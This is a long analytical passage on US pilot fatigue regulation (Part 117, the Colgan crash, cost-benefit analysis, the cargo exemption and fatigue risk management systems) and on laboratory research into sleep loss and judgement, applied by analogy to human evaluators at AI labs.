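The captain of flight 3407 reported for duty at 1:30 p.m. on 12 February 2009, and the plane crashed 8 hours and 47 minutes later, at about 10:17 p.m. For a start between 1 p.m. and 4:59 p.m., the table allows 12 hours of duty with up to four flights, so his duty could have lasted until 1:30 the next morning. Even with seven or more flights, the limit for that start time is 10.5 hours.

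He also had more than 21 hours off beforehand, over twice the required ten. His previous working day, which lasted just under ten hours, would have been legal with any number of flights. He had flown 16 hours in the past week, so he was probably far below the weekly cap.

The first officer was returning from days off, so the ten-hour minimum would not have stopped her either. Her overnight journey from Seattle would have counted as her own time, because the airline had not ordered it. The three-hour time difference would not have counted, because Seattle and Newark are only about 48 degrees of longitude apart and the regulations require 60 for a new region. Applying the table using Seattle time would actually have allowed her a longer duty day, since 1:30 p.m. in Newark is 10:30 a.m. in Seattle.

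None of the new limits on hours would have barred this crew from flying.

The remaining provision, the fitness-for-duty clause, would have barred Colgan from letting either pilot fly after reporting being too tired. But it works only if pilots speak up, and neither had mentioned being tired. Having to declare herself fit would have made the first officer formally consider her condition, but she would still have had to pay for a hotel if she withdrew from the flight.

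The clause would have made more difference to Colgan's managers, who decided after the crash to refuse most fatigue calls from pilots who had just had 12 hours of rest. Part 117 makes no exception for pilots who have just had time off, so such a policy would be very hard to reconcile with it.

### The proposals that the FAA dropped

The 2010 proposal would have required airlines to assess for themselves whether each pilot was fit to fly, as well as relying on the pilot's own report. Of the provisions dropped from the final rule, this one would in theory have been the most likely to stop the Colgan crew from flying.

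The FAA removed it along with several other provisions that it considered too costly or impractical. A supervisor would have had to judge fatigue from a pilot's appearance and conversation, and the Colgan captain had seemed well rested to a colleague the day before the crash. A check might catch someone who could barely stand, but it would probably miss a pilot who was six hours short of sleep but seemed cheerful. It could also encourage pilots to rely on the supervisor's approval instead of their own judgement.

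The other major provision the FAA dropped was a test of whether airlines' schedules were realistic. The proposal would have required actual duty periods to match the scheduled ones at least 95 per cent of the time. Without such a test, an airline can schedule an 11-hour day that everyone knows will take 12.5 hours, then claim each overrun was unforeseen.

UPS, the parcel carrier, objected that the test would count an overrun against the airline even when the pilot was not dangerously tired, such as when an eight-hour day took nine hours. UPS wanted the FAA to compare actual hours with the legal maximum instead. Several pilots' unions wanted a stricter version that covered each flight separately, because otherwise an airline could keep a flight with an unrealistic schedule and move it into a shorter day.

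The final rule is much closer to what UPS asked for. Airlines have to report only the days that go over the legal limits by more than 30 minutes. This saves them a lot of paperwork but makes it harder to spot a schedule that regularly runs up to the limit and slightly past it.

The FAA also dropped a planned cap on total duty, which would have included office work and training as well as flying, because it had come to see the cap as largely unnecessary. As a result, a pilot's administrative work counts towards the 60-hour weekly cap only if the pilot does it before or between flights, with no proper rest period before the next flight.

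One change favoured pilots. The proposed rule required nine hours of rest, counted from arrival at the hotel. The final rule requires ten hours, counted from release from duty, and separately protects eight hours for sleep.

### What the rule cost and what it was worth

Federal agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of a major rule before they adopt it. The FAA estimated that its 2010 proposal would cost $1,254 million over ten years but bring only $659 million in benefits. The final rule would cost $390 million, including $236 million for flight operations (mostly for rearranging crews), $138 million for places to sleep on aircraft, and $16 million for training.

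The FAA based its two estimates of the rule's benefits on six passenger-plane accidents from a ten-year period that it considered related to fatigue. Its accident investigators scored how likely the rule would have been to prevent each one, and the scores averaged 52.5 per cent.

The base estimate assumes that future accidents will resemble past ones. Multiplying the deaths in each accident by its score gives about six lives saved a year. The FAA values each life at $6.2 million, the figure the Department of Transportation used for preventing one death. That comes to about $37 million a year. Another $0.6 million a year for damaged aircraft brings the ten-year total to $376 million.

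The high estimate uses only the three accidents in which everyone on board died. At 52.5 per cent effectiveness, the rule would prevent 1.575 such accidents in ten years. The FAA assumed that each would involve an 88-seat regional jet, 77 per cent full, with four crew, or about 72 people in all. Counting the value of the plane as well as the lives, preventing one accident is worth $454.6 million, and preventing 1.575 is worth $716 million.

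The FAA also discounted the figures, since costs and benefits that arrive later count for less. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | No discounting | Discounted at 3% | Discounted at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 390 | 338 | 297 |
| Benefits, base estimate | 376 | 311 | 247 |
| Benefits, high estimate | 716 | 593 | 470 |

In the FAA's base estimate, the rule's costs exceed its benefits. The FAA adopted it anyway and gave two main reasons. Planes had become larger and fuller since the accidents in its sample, so a future crash would probably kill more people. The rule would also improve pilots' long-term health, a benefit the FAA had not tried to measure but thought might be large enough to make up the difference. It added that the benefit of preventing a single crash with 61 people on board would equal the rule's entire cost.

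The first reason is convincing. The second may well be true, but an unmeasured benefit can justify nearly any rule whose measured benefits fall slightly short of its costs. Discounting at 7 per cent also widens the gap to $50 million.

The 52.5 per cent score matters more than either. If the investigators' scores had averaged 54.5 per cent, the undiscounted base estimate would have broken even. On the high estimate, the rule's benefits exceed its costs at any average above about 29 per cent. Nobody can measure the score directly, because it is a judgement about how accidents would have gone under rules that did not exist at the time.

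Choosing which accidents to include raises the same difficulty as the argument over Colgan. At the average score, a crash that kills 50 people adds about $163 million to the base estimate, far more than the $14 million by which that estimate falls short. An analyst who sided with the NTSB majority might leave such a crash out of the sample, while one who sided with Hersman, the board's dissenting chair, would include it.

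The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumptions matter and because it helped the FAA limit the rule's costs. The final rule's estimated costs were 69 per cent lower than the proposal's and its estimated benefits 43 per cent lower, although part of the difference comes from exempting cargo flights and from using ten years of accidents instead of twenty. An AI lab could estimate how much a duty limit would delay its work, but it has no comparable record of fatal accidents from which to estimate the benefits.

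### The exemption for cargo pilots

The proposal covered cargo flights, but the final rule lets cargo airlines choose whether to comply. The FAA put the cost of including them at $306 million over ten years. Preventing one fatal cargo crash would save between $20.35 million and $32.55 million, depending on whether two or four crew members were on board. By those figures, the rule would have had to prevent roughly 9 to 15 fatal cargo crashes over that period to cover that cost.

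The cargo airlines had lobbied hard against the proposed rule. In a July 2011 presentation to the White House, the Cargo Airline Association (2011) called it "fatally flawed" and said it offered virtually no safety benefit. Cargo carriers also told the FAA that their pilots flew fewer hours than passenger pilots, and that the carriers had spent millions of dollars on good places for pilots to sleep while workers sorted the packages.

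The pilots' side replied, in Hersman's words, that "a tired pilot is a tired pilot". The FAA itself had rejected special treatment for charter airlines on the grounds that the causes of fatigue are universal. Cargo pilots also do more of their flying at night and across time zones, the two conditions that the new rule treats most strictly. Robert Travis, president of the Independent Pilots Association, the union for UPS pilots, compared the voluntary scheme to letting truckers opt out of drunk-driving laws.

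Cargo pilots are probably at least as tired as passenger pilots, so fatigue doesn't justify exempting them. But a passenger crash kills many more people, and a regulator that has to justify a rule's costs can reasonably take that into account. The FAA's figures count only the crew and the plane, which is a weak point because a cargo plane can also crash into a house, as passenger flight 3407 did, or collide with a passenger plane.

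The union went to court in December 2011. While preparing its defence, the FAA found errors in its estimate of the cargo costs, and in May 2012 it asked the court to pause the case while it corrected them. It hired a government research centre to redo the analysis. The FAA published the first corrected version in December 2012 and kept the exemption. Travis objected that Congress had not meant to deal with fatigue "only if the price-is-right", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012). Members of Congress introduced bills to end the exemption, and the airlines' trade group called the bills "ill-advised" (AINonline, 2013).

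The final correction, in December 2014, made the case for including cargo look much worse. The FAA now estimated the cost at $452 million and the benefits at $3 million to $10 million.

By then the legal dispute was mainly about whether the FAA could consider cost. The unions pointed out that the 2010 Act required the FAA to rely on science and did not include cost among the twelve factors it listed. The UPS pilots' lawyers added that the FAA had treated cargo and passenger crews alike for more than 70 years, according to AVweb. The FAA replied that the Act also allowed it to consider "any other matters" it thought appropriate, and that agencies had weighed costs and benefits since 1981.

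In *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the FAA's exemption of cargo pilots. They held that the agency had read the Act reasonably and that its analysis was not arbitrary. They did not decide whether the exemption was wise.

### Amendments up to 2026

The FAA made several corrections before the rule took effect, starting with the effective date, which it had first printed as 14 January. It also answered questions from airlines and pilots in its *Clarification of Flight, Duty, and Rest Requirements*, published in March 2013.

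The 2012 text barred flight duty that would exceed 60 hours in a week "and" 190 hours in 28 days, which could be read as applying only when a pilot exceeded both limits. A correction changed "and" to "or". Another change slightly eased the reporting requirement for airlines. They must still report any flight time over the limit, but no longer have to tell the FAA how they will prevent it from happening again.

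The FAA last amended these provisions in November 2013, and in June 2026 the duty table was identical to the one published in 2012. Airlines still need an approved fatigue risk management system to exceed its limits.

A dispute about breaks during the working day may lead to the next change. Flight crews have successfully sued airlines over mandatory rest periods (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Aims to Block State, Local Crew Break Requirements*). In July 2026 the FAA proposed a federal standard that would override state and local laws on meal and rest breaks for airline crews (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Federal Standard for Crew Breaks*). Aviation groups were still pressing the agency for a uniform standard in September (Walsh, 2026, *Aviation Groups Urge FAA to Assert Federal Authority Over Pilot Duty, Rest*).

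## How a fatigue risk management system works

An airline needs a fatigue risk management system (FRMS) to exceed a limit in Part 117. ICAO defines an FRMS as a data-driven means of continuously monitoring and managing the safety risks of fatigue. Seah, Gan and colleagues (2021) write in *Proposed Data-Driven Approach for Occupational Risk Management of Aircrew Fatigue* that the system should be based on scientific knowledge and operational experience, and aim to keep staff adequately alert. ICAO's standards for these systems took effect in December 2011, the same month the FAA issued its own rule.

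Regulators added such systems to fixed limits because the law is only a rough guide to how tiring a schedule is. The US pilots' union complained in ALPA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems* (2008) that airlines could schedule flights that were legal but not necessarily safe. *Elusive Bright Line* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports that Tom Nesthus, an FAA research psychologist, told a 2011 symposium that every airline had some flights that could be considered unsafe because of fatigue, "but they are flown legally". Both were describing the older limits, which allowed the same hours by night as by day. Part 117 accounts better for the time of day, but no table of limits can account for a noisy hotel or a badly timed nap.

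A schedule can also break a limit and still be reasonable. In 2005 the British regulator let easyJet, a low-cost airline, exceed a limit of three early starts in a row. Its pilots had been working three early duties and three late ones, followed by three days off. Under the new roster they worked five early duties, took two days off, worked five late duties and then took four days off. This gave them a break between early and late duties and raised their share of days off from 33 to 37.5 per cent.

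### The parts of the system

An FRMS needs a written policy that sets out who runs it and what managers and crew each have to do. According to the FAA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems for Aviation Safety* (2010, new version issued in 2013), the policy should also explain how the airline will replace someone who reports being too tired, and should protect that person from pressure to fly anyway. The guide by IATA, ICAO and IFALPA includes sample policy statements for airlines to adapt.

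The airline then looks for schedules and conditions that make crews tired. ICAO describes three ways of doing this.

- **Predictive** methods examine a schedule before anyone flies it. FedEx, the cargo airline, runs its planned trips through an alertness model, a formula that predicts alertness from sleep, time awake and time of day.
- **Proactive** methods measure fatigue during normal operations. FedEx pilots fly packages into a hub at night and nap while workers sort them. Activity monitors on crews at Indianapolis showed that pilots woke at the same time each day even when their next flight was late. One crew lost two hours of possible sleep in a week this way.
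- **Reactive** methods start from something that has already gone wrong. United Airlines examined 365 breaches of the duty and flight-time limits that it had to report for the third quarter of 2016. It classed 44 of them as within its control, and 36 of those were mainly due to maintenance.

These examples come from airline slides published with Baker (2016), *Identifying and Mitigating Fatigue as a Safety Risk*.

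For each hazard, the airline estimates how tired the crew is likely to be and what could happen if they made a mistake. It can then add a pilot, lengthen a layover, or move a departure so the landing falls outside the circadian low. It also needs ways to catch errors by people who are tired despite these measures, and the FAA suggests training crews to check each other's work.

To prevent the lost naps, FedEx took over waking its pilots. If a flight is late, the automated call comes later, so the pilots can keep sleeping. FedEx, which has more than 4,300 pilots, estimates that this gives them about 5,000 extra hours a month in total in which to sleep, though they may not sleep for all of that time. A duty limit would not have revealed the problem, because the schedule already gave crews time to rest. FedEx also didn't need permission to exceed any limit to fix it.

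Safety assurance means checking whether the measures work. Airlines track performance indicators, such as how sleepy pilots say they are just before descent. Seah and colleagues propose alert thresholds for several of these, such as acting on any rating above 6 on a nine-point sleepiness scale. But they warn that fixed limits on self-ratings could discourage crews from reporting honestly how sleepy they are.

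Some attendees at the 2011 symposium wanted software to classify flights as safe or unsafe, perhaps by requiring predicted alertness of at least 77.5 per cent of a crew's best. The scientists there objected. Martin Moore-Ede, whose company Circadian studied fatigue for American Airlines, worried that people would become less careful once a schedule had met an arbitrary threshold.

Moore-Ede's study tried to measure flying performance directly. It followed 70 American Airlines pilots on transatlantic flights and used aircraft data to identify unstable approaches, in which the plane is not properly set up for landing. These were more common on trips that fatigue modelling rated as high-risk. An unstable approach matters much more than a slow button press, but it also has many more causes. Greg Belenky, who ran a parallel study for Continental, noted that some scientists doubted the link, partly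 because pilots may still be groggy from a nap shortly before the approach.

Staff also need to know how the system works. Delta Air Lines gives its pilots two 45-minute courses on fatigue and three 15-minute refreshers, and pays them to complete these outside working hours. Schedulers take a separate 45-minute course. Delta also acknowledges every fatigue report and regularly tells pilots what it has learned from these reports.

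A committee usually runs the system. The international guide calls it a Fatigue Safety Action Group, and the FAA suggests including schedulers, safety and marketing staff, and employee representatives. FedEx divides the work among four groups. In one, the company and the pilots' union review each month's schedules together. Another manages data collection with outside researchers. The mix of people matters because a scheduler may know why a trip departs at 4 a.m. but not how well pilots can sleep in the hotel at noon.

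### Applying to exceed a limit

United's Island Hopper, a long trip with several stops between Guam and Honolulu, exceeded the limits of Part 117, so United had to show the FAA that the trip was as safe as one within those limits.

*FRMS Data Collection Requirements and Best Practices* (Nesthus, 2016) describes an approval process with five phases and nine checkpoints, called gates. An airline first discusses its plans with the FAA and then applies formally. Next it submits its procedures and a plan for collecting data, including predictions of how tired crews will be. Flying the trip would still be illegal, so the airline asks for an exemption to operate it while researchers study the crews. The airline then analyses the results and submits them to the FAA, which decides whether to authorize the operation and on what conditions.

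The FAA recommends several measurements, because each has weaknesses that the others partly make up for.

- **Sleep.** Pilots keep a diary and wear a wrist monitor, which infers sleep from movement. They start three days before the trip and continue for at least three days afterwards.
- **Reaction time.** Pilots take a five- or ten-minute test in which they respond to a signal that appears at random intervals. They take it before take-off, on reaching cruising altitude, before each rest break, just before descent and after landing.
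- **Sleepiness and fatigue.** Pilots rate their sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), and their fatigue from 1 (fully alert) to 7 (unable to function effectively).

Researchers collect the same data on a legal flight, which the FAA calls a safety standard operation. This flight should resemble the proposed one in its crew, aircraft, rest facilities, time of day, direction and length. Otherwise an airline could compare its proposed flight with the most exhausting one the law permits.

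*The effect of long-duration, multi-segment flights on pilot sleep and performance* (Lamp, 2016) compares the Island Hopper with a legal trip known as the Triangle. Each of the 36 pilots in the sample flew both trips, so differences between individuals could not explain the results. The table shows the Island Hopper average minus the Triangle average, with the 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets.

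| Measure | Outbound | Inbound |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep during the flight, minutes | 17 (−4 to 38) | 45 (20 to 71) |
| Test performance (higher is better) | 0.22 (0.01 to 0.43) | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.64) |
| Fatigue rating (lower is better) | −0.52 (−1.04 to 0) | −0.83 (−1.28 to −0.38) |
| Sleepiness rating (lower is better) | −0.58 (−1.31 to 0.15) | −1.23 (−1.85 to −0.61) |

The trip that exceeded the limits had better results on every measure, although chance could explain some of the outbound differences. By November 2016, United listed the Island Hopper among its active FRMS authorities, along with flights from California to Sydney, Melbourne and Singapore.

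The pilots knew which trip was being tested, and anyone who wanted to keep it could have skewed their ratings in its favor. The reaction tests are harder to manipulate, and they agree with the ratings. A deeper problem is that the comparison can only show that the Island Hopper was no worse than the Triangle. If the Triangle was very tiring, the Island Hopper could pass and still be too tiring. The method therefore relies on the legal limits being roughly right. An AI lab, which has no duty limits, would first have to decide what to compare its schedules with.

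### What counts as equally safe

Section 117.7 of the regulations requires an equivalent level of safety. Airlines show this by comparing sleep and alertness, because a single route has far too few accidents to compare.

Steven Hursh, a fatigue scientist who advises the FAA, explained in slides presented with Nesthus how an airline compares a new flight with a legal one. The airline first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. It then has to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new flight is not worse than the legal one by more than that margin. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small study will often find none even when one flight is clearly worse.

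Suppose the margin is 10 minutes of sleep. Pilots in a study slept 2 minutes less on the new flight, with a confidence interval from 15 minutes less to 11 minutes more. The difference is not statistically significant, but the flight fails because the true loss could be as much as 15 minutes. On the Island Hopper, the largest loss in the confidence intervals for sleep was about 4 minutes, so the trip would pass with almost any sensible margin.

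Seah and colleagues studied whether three pilots could safely fly from Brunei to London, a flight of nearly 15 hours, in place of the usual four. Each pilot rested in the bunk for an average of 3.8 hours with a crew of three, compared with 5.6 hours with a crew of four. After 12 hours of flight, reaction times averaged 273 milliseconds with three pilots and 267 with four. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the smaller crew was no worse off.

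The study had 19 participants, but only six of them flew in both kinds of crew. Six others were studied only in a crew of four, and the table of participants lists the remaining seven as having "rejected" the three-pilot crew. If they refused because they expected it to be exhausting, the study lost the people most likely to do badly. Reaction times also varied so much between pilots that the study could easily have missed a real slowing of tens of milliseconds. The result is compatible with three pilots being enough, but falls well short of the FAA's standard.

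Delta's application to change its rest breaks shows how much work meeting that standard can take. On flights with three pilots, each sleeps in turn. Part 117 requires the pilot who will land the plane to have two hours available for rest in the second half of the duty period. On shorter flights, this forced the landing pilot to take the last of the three breaks. Pilots had usually preferred the second break, which fell between meal services and was quieter. Delta asked for permission to let them choose which break to take.

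*Preparing Safety Cases for Operating Outside Prescriptive Fatigue Risk Management Regulations* (Gander, Mangie and colleagues, 2017) describes the case that Delta made. Delta listed 4,151 flights scheduled for April 2014 that the change would cover. On the longest of them, a landing pilot who slept in the second break would have been awake for just over four hours at the start of the descent, compared with 50 minutes after the third break. But the third break often fell when the body clock makes sleep difficult. More than a third of the flights could also legally operate with two pilots and no sleep during the flight.

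The FAA wanted more evidence and suspended the rule so that Delta could collect it. Pilots returned 280 surveys. Almost 95 per cent of landing pilots took the second break, and the surveys showed no difference between the two breaks in sleep, sleepiness or fatigue. The FAA then asked for an equivalence test.

Gander and colleagues had to choose a margin, and no experiment had established how much lost sleep would matter in a break this short. The FAA suggested setting it as a proportion of the sleep pilots got. The researchers had earlier used 15 per cent for much longer flights, and here that came to 13 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 7 minutes less to 8 minutes more, so the breaks counted as equivalent, but they would not have with a margin of 5 per cent, or about four minutes. The researchers advise caution about this result.

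Another weakness in the data is that the survey compared pilots with different jobs ahead of them, as well as different breaks. Nearly everyone who took the second break was landing the plane, and nearly everyone who took the third was monitoring the landing. The FAA's decision to approve the change in 2014 still looks reasonable, because the landing pilot's break could start no more than an hour before the second half of the duty period, and the change restored what crews had done before.

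Choosing the equivalence margin is a broader problem. In *Delta*, a paper named after the statistical term, Lamp, Rempe and Belenky (2021) call for government agencies and others who use these margins to set them together. Until they do, each airline has to negotiate much of what "equivalent" means.

### How an FRMS differs from other safety programs

Every US scheduled airline must have a fatigue risk management plan (FRMP) for its pilots. The plan shares many parts with an FRMS, including a scheme for rest, a reporting system and a way of monitoring crews. According to FAA guidance for inspectors (2013), the plan is a foundation for an FRMS but does not meet all the requirements for one. In particular, the airline needs no evidence that flights over the limit are safe, because the plan does not allow any. In 2018 Congress extended the requirement to have a plan to flight attendants, according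 to the FAA's *Flight Attendant Fatigue Risk Management Plan*.

Airlines also have a general safety management system, which covers every kind of operational risk, from icing to maintenance errors. An FRMS can be part of it and uses similar methods, but only an FRMS allows an airline to exceed a duty limit. The FAA (2025) tells its staff that an airline may not ignore a rule because it has decided to accept the risk. If the limit is 14 hours and managers decide that a 15-hour duty is an acceptable risk, they still need the FAA's approval.

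### The dispute over flexibility

Supporters value FRMSs because airlines can tailor them closely to a particular operation. Melissa Mallis, a fatigue scientist, told the 2011 symposium that FRMSs let airlines judge schedules case by case and adapt as conditions change. Experience with the longest flights supports this. Airlines found ways to operate trips of more than 16 hours with what Rosenkrans describes as a consistently acceptable level of risk.

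The main worry is that airlines will use the system to get around the limits. An airline has a commercial reason to study a flight it wants to lengthen, but much less reason to study a legal flight that it might then have to shorten. If airlines use their data mostly to support requests for longer duty periods, duty periods will tend to grow, even if each request is sound.

Pilots' organizations have supported FRMSs conditionally. The international pilots' federation helped write the standard guide, and ALPA holds that under any FRMS every crew member should be adequately rested immediately before flying. The FAA says that an FRMS "complements" fixed limits, and the NTSB says much the same of fatigue management plans. This is true of the system as a whole, because the limits remain the default and the standard of comparison. But when an approved flight exceeds a limit, the FRMS replaces that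 limit for its crew.

Critics also point to conflicts of interest. Seah and colleagues report the concern that the same fatigue specialists may advise both airlines and regulators, and that airlines without a strong safety culture may suppress problems. The field is small. Delta paid for the research behind its application, and two of the paper's six authors worked for the airline. The paper thanks Hursh as an adviser to the FAA and cites a personal communication from him about fatigue after midnight. This makes outside review more valuable, though it doesn't show that the approval was wrong.

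Seah and colleagues reply that objective data resolve such conflicts. Data help, but their own study shows that the results depend heavily on who takes part and what the researchers count as a difference. A better safeguard is the requirement that the FAA approve the design of a validation study before the airline begins it.

The FAA makes it hard for airlines to use an FRMS to get around the limits. ICAO lets regulators approve minor variations without a full FRMS, but the FAA requires one for any departure from Part 117. Delta had to produce a survey, a sleep analysis and an equivalence test just to change the order of its pilots' naps. This caution could deter airlines with sensible proposals, especially small airlines that cannot afford the research.

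### Missing reports and the number of approvals

Once a flight has approval, the airline relies heavily on pilots to report when they are tired. A non-punitive reporting policy is supposed to make this safe for them. At Delta, a pilot who is too tired to work must call the airline and file a safety report if they want a review with their name removed.

Many cases probably still go unreported. United recorded 1,794 "fatigue events" in 2.83 million flight duty periods between January 2014 and September 2016, or about one in every 1,580. Some of those duties started before dawn or ran late into the night, so crews were probably too tired more often than that. But nobody can calculate the number of missing reports from this figure.

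Even under a non-punitive policy, some tired pilots do not report their fatigue. Some know they are tired but keep quiet, perhaps because they would lose pay, as at Colgan. Others do not realize how impaired they are, which the FAA warns is especially likely when they are already short of sleep. The FAA therefore advises airlines to compare fatigue reports with procedural errors and data from the aircraft. If reports fall, schedules may have improved or pilots may have stopped trusting the system, and airlines can use the other data to help tell which.

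Figures on how many US airlines hold an FRMS approval are indirect. Mallis estimated in 2011 that 35 US carriers had adopted an FRMS at least partially, but that was before Part 117 existed. The trade association for regional airlines then expected 80 per cent of its members to have one. The FAA's *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2021), an estimate of the rule's paperwork, allowed for five new programs, which may not all be FRMSs. The FAA (2026) still describes an FRMS as optional for airlines. The number of airlines would in any case be a poor measure of how often crews exceed the limits, because each approval covers a specific operation, and United alone listed six in 2016.

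## Laboratory experiments on sleep loss and judgement

Airlines assess a schedule partly by how quickly its pilots press a button in a reaction test. Someone who approves releases at an AI lab rarely has to react quickly, so it matters which other abilities sleep loss harms.

In laboratory experiments, sleep loss harms attention most and structured reasoning much less. An evaluator needs attention to spot the odd record among hundreds of records of a model's behaviour, and reasoning to decide whether a result supports a conclusion. Sleep loss also seems to make people worse at changing a plan, which someone has to do when a late result contradicts what everyone expected. The clearest evidence for this effect, though, comes from people who had been awake for more than 30 hours.

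### Attention

Sleep researchers often measure attention with the psychomotor vigilance test, a kind of reaction test that airlines also give their pilots. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. Sleepy people lapse more often, which researchers attribute to microsleeps, very short periods of a sleep-like state.

Several experiments have compared tiredness with drunkenness, as Hersman did in the Colgan case. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, found that moderate fatigue impaired performance more than the legal limit of alcohol did. Another team tested 39 transport and army employees during 28 hours without sleep, and also after measured doses of alcohol. According to the editorial *Fatigue*, people who had got up at about 6 a.m. and stayed awake for 17 to 19 hours performed as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent,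 or worse. They reached that point between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., when AI lab staff might well be working just before a launch.

Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003), in *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, criticised earlier comparisons of sleep loss with drunkenness. People get better at a test each time they take it, which can distort the results, and the usual statistic measured the change poorly. A tired person and a drunk one can also get the same score by making different mistakes. The comparison shows roughly how large the effect of sleep loss is on simple tests, but it doesn't show that someone working at midnight weighs evidence the way a drunk person does.

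People can also lose attention without staying up all night. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this in 2003, with 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. They randomly assigned 35 to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. The other 13 went three nights without sleep.

Soon reports in *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026) that the six-hour group got steadily worse, while the eight-hour group showed no reliable decline. By the end, the six-hour group's attention and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) were as poor as after one full night without sleep. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), Belenky and colleagues followed 66 volunteers for a week and found a similar build-up. Lapses rose steadily among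 those allowed three hours in bed.

Sleeping six hours a night during a sprint could harm an evaluator's attention as much as an all-nighter, though a manager would be much less likely to notice the harm.

### Noticing one's own tiredness

Van Dongen's participants regularly rated how sleepy they felt. Their ratings rose soon after the short nights began and then only a little more, while their test results kept getting worse. The four-hour group gave much the same ratings as the six-hour group, despite doing worse on the tests.

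After one bad night, most people know they are sleepy, and they may even feel worse than they perform. The meta-analysis *Effects of sleep deprivation on performance* (1996) pooled the results of 19 studies and found that sleep loss affected mood more than thinking or movement. An experiment, *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, found larger effects on how alert people felt than on their working memory.

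After several short nights, people stop feeling sleepier, but their performance keeps declining. An evaluator on the tenth day of a sprint might honestly report being no more tired than on the third. A rule that relies on people to declare themselves unfit should therefore work better after a single sleepless night than after two weeks of short ones.

### Attention and reasoning compared

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, by Lim and Dinges, combined 70 articles published up to 2008, with 1,533 participants. Nearly all participants had gone without sleep for 24 to 48 hours. The table gives the change in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. A negative number means people did worse.

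| Ability | Measure | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Lapses | −0.76 | −0.95 to −0.58 |
| Working memory | Accuracy | −0.56 | −0.74 to −0.37 |
| Complex attention | Accuracy | −0.48 | −0.64 to −0.32 |
| Short-term memory | Recall | −0.38 | −0.65 to −0.12 |
| Processing speed | Accuracy | −0.25 | −0.50 to 0.01 |
| Reasoning | Accuracy | −0.13 | −0.27 to 0.02 |

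The effect on simple attention would take an average person down to roughly the 22nd percentile of rested people. The effect on reasoning would take them only to about the 45th, and could be due to chance. Lim and Dinges note that they had few reasoning results to combine, so they could have missed a small effect.

The reasoning figure also covers only pattern puzzles, short logic tests, vocabulary exercises and similar tasks. Lim and Dinges left out experiments on decision-making because those experiments measured such different things that an average would have meant little. The most thorough comparison of abilities therefore has no figure for decision-making, the ability that matters most to a release approver.

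Researchers have three main explanations for the pattern in the table. The first is that performance declines most on dull tasks because people need more willpower to keep at them, while an absorbing problem holds their attention. If this is right, sleep loss is more likely to impair an evaluator reading the four-hundredth transcript than a committee arguing about a safeguard. The second is that sleep loss particularly affects the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and suppressing habitual responses. In that case, the committee might do badly too, even if the argument is lively. The third is that sleep loss lowers general alertness, and other mental abilities decline as a result.

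Lim and Dinges do not rule any of these out, but they think lapses of attention may be the simplest explanation for most real accidents. That is plausible for drivers, who can leave the road if their eyes close for four seconds. But an evaluator who nods off for that long loses her place and rereads the line. She is more likely to do harm by skimming a long record and missing an important passage.

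Sleep loss also makes it harder to learn. A pair of meta-analyses, *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, found that people who went without sleep before studying something remembered it about 0.62 standard deviations less well, compared with 0.28 when they lost sleep afterwards. This could matter when evaluators have to learn an unfamiliar testing tool during a sprint.

### Changing a plan

The sleep researcher Horne argued in 1988 that intelligence tests are a poor guide to the effects of sleep loss, because they are interesting enough that tired people make an extra effort and because they give possible answers to choose from. A release approver who has to explain a strange test result isn't given a list of explanations that includes the correct one.

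Harrison and Horne used a more open-ended task in *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making* (1999). Ten healthy, motivated people learned to play a marketing game in which they had to keep revising their decisions as new information arrived. Each took part in two 36-hour trials, one with a night's sleep and one without. Because the game involved a lot of reading, they also took a critical reasoning test to check whether they could still understand written material.

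Sleep loss had no effect on the reasoning test. But after 32 to 36 hours awake, the players made more rigid decisions, repeated their mistakes, and struggled to recognise that the situation had changed. Their play collapsed even though they were trying hard.

Ten people are too few to estimate how large this effect usually is. The timing also limits how far the result applies to a lab. Someone who gets up at 7 a.m. on Monday has been awake for 32 hours by 3 p.m. on Tuesday. The result is a good reason not to work through the night and then decide on a release the next afternoon, but it is weak evidence about the judgement of someone who stays at the office until midnight.

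Whitney, Hinson and colleagues ran a more direct test of the ability to change course in *Feedback Blunting* (2015). They randomly assigned 13 of 26 adults to stay awake for 62 hours, while the others slept normally. Participants saw a series of numbers and learned from feedback which ones to respond to. The researchers then reversed the rule without telling the participants.

Rested participants caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, according to *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations*. The sleep-deprived group had some trouble learning the original rule and far more trouble after it changed. They also had more lapses of attention, but these did not account for the failure to adapt. Their skin's electrical response to feedback was weaker, which suggests that they could recognise their errors but did not react to them much.

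This is the best evidence that sleep loss impairs judgement in ways beyond making people inattentive. Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* compares the task to a surgeon noticing a change in a patient's vital signs during an operation. A sleep-deprived evaluator at an AI lab might learn that a broken tool had caused a low score, accept this, and still leave the original conclusion in the report.

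The effect doesn't seem to depend on sleep loss as extreme as 62 hours awake. Lim, Bennett and Drummond (2025) report in *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* that a follow-up experiment found the same weak response to feedback after 30.5 hours.

Their own experiment tested short nights, which are probably much more common at AI labs. They asked 36 adults to spend five hours in bed each night for one week and nine hours for another. At the end of each week, participants played a game with two islands, where one island gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. On most turns, there was a 10 per cent chance that the two rates would swap.

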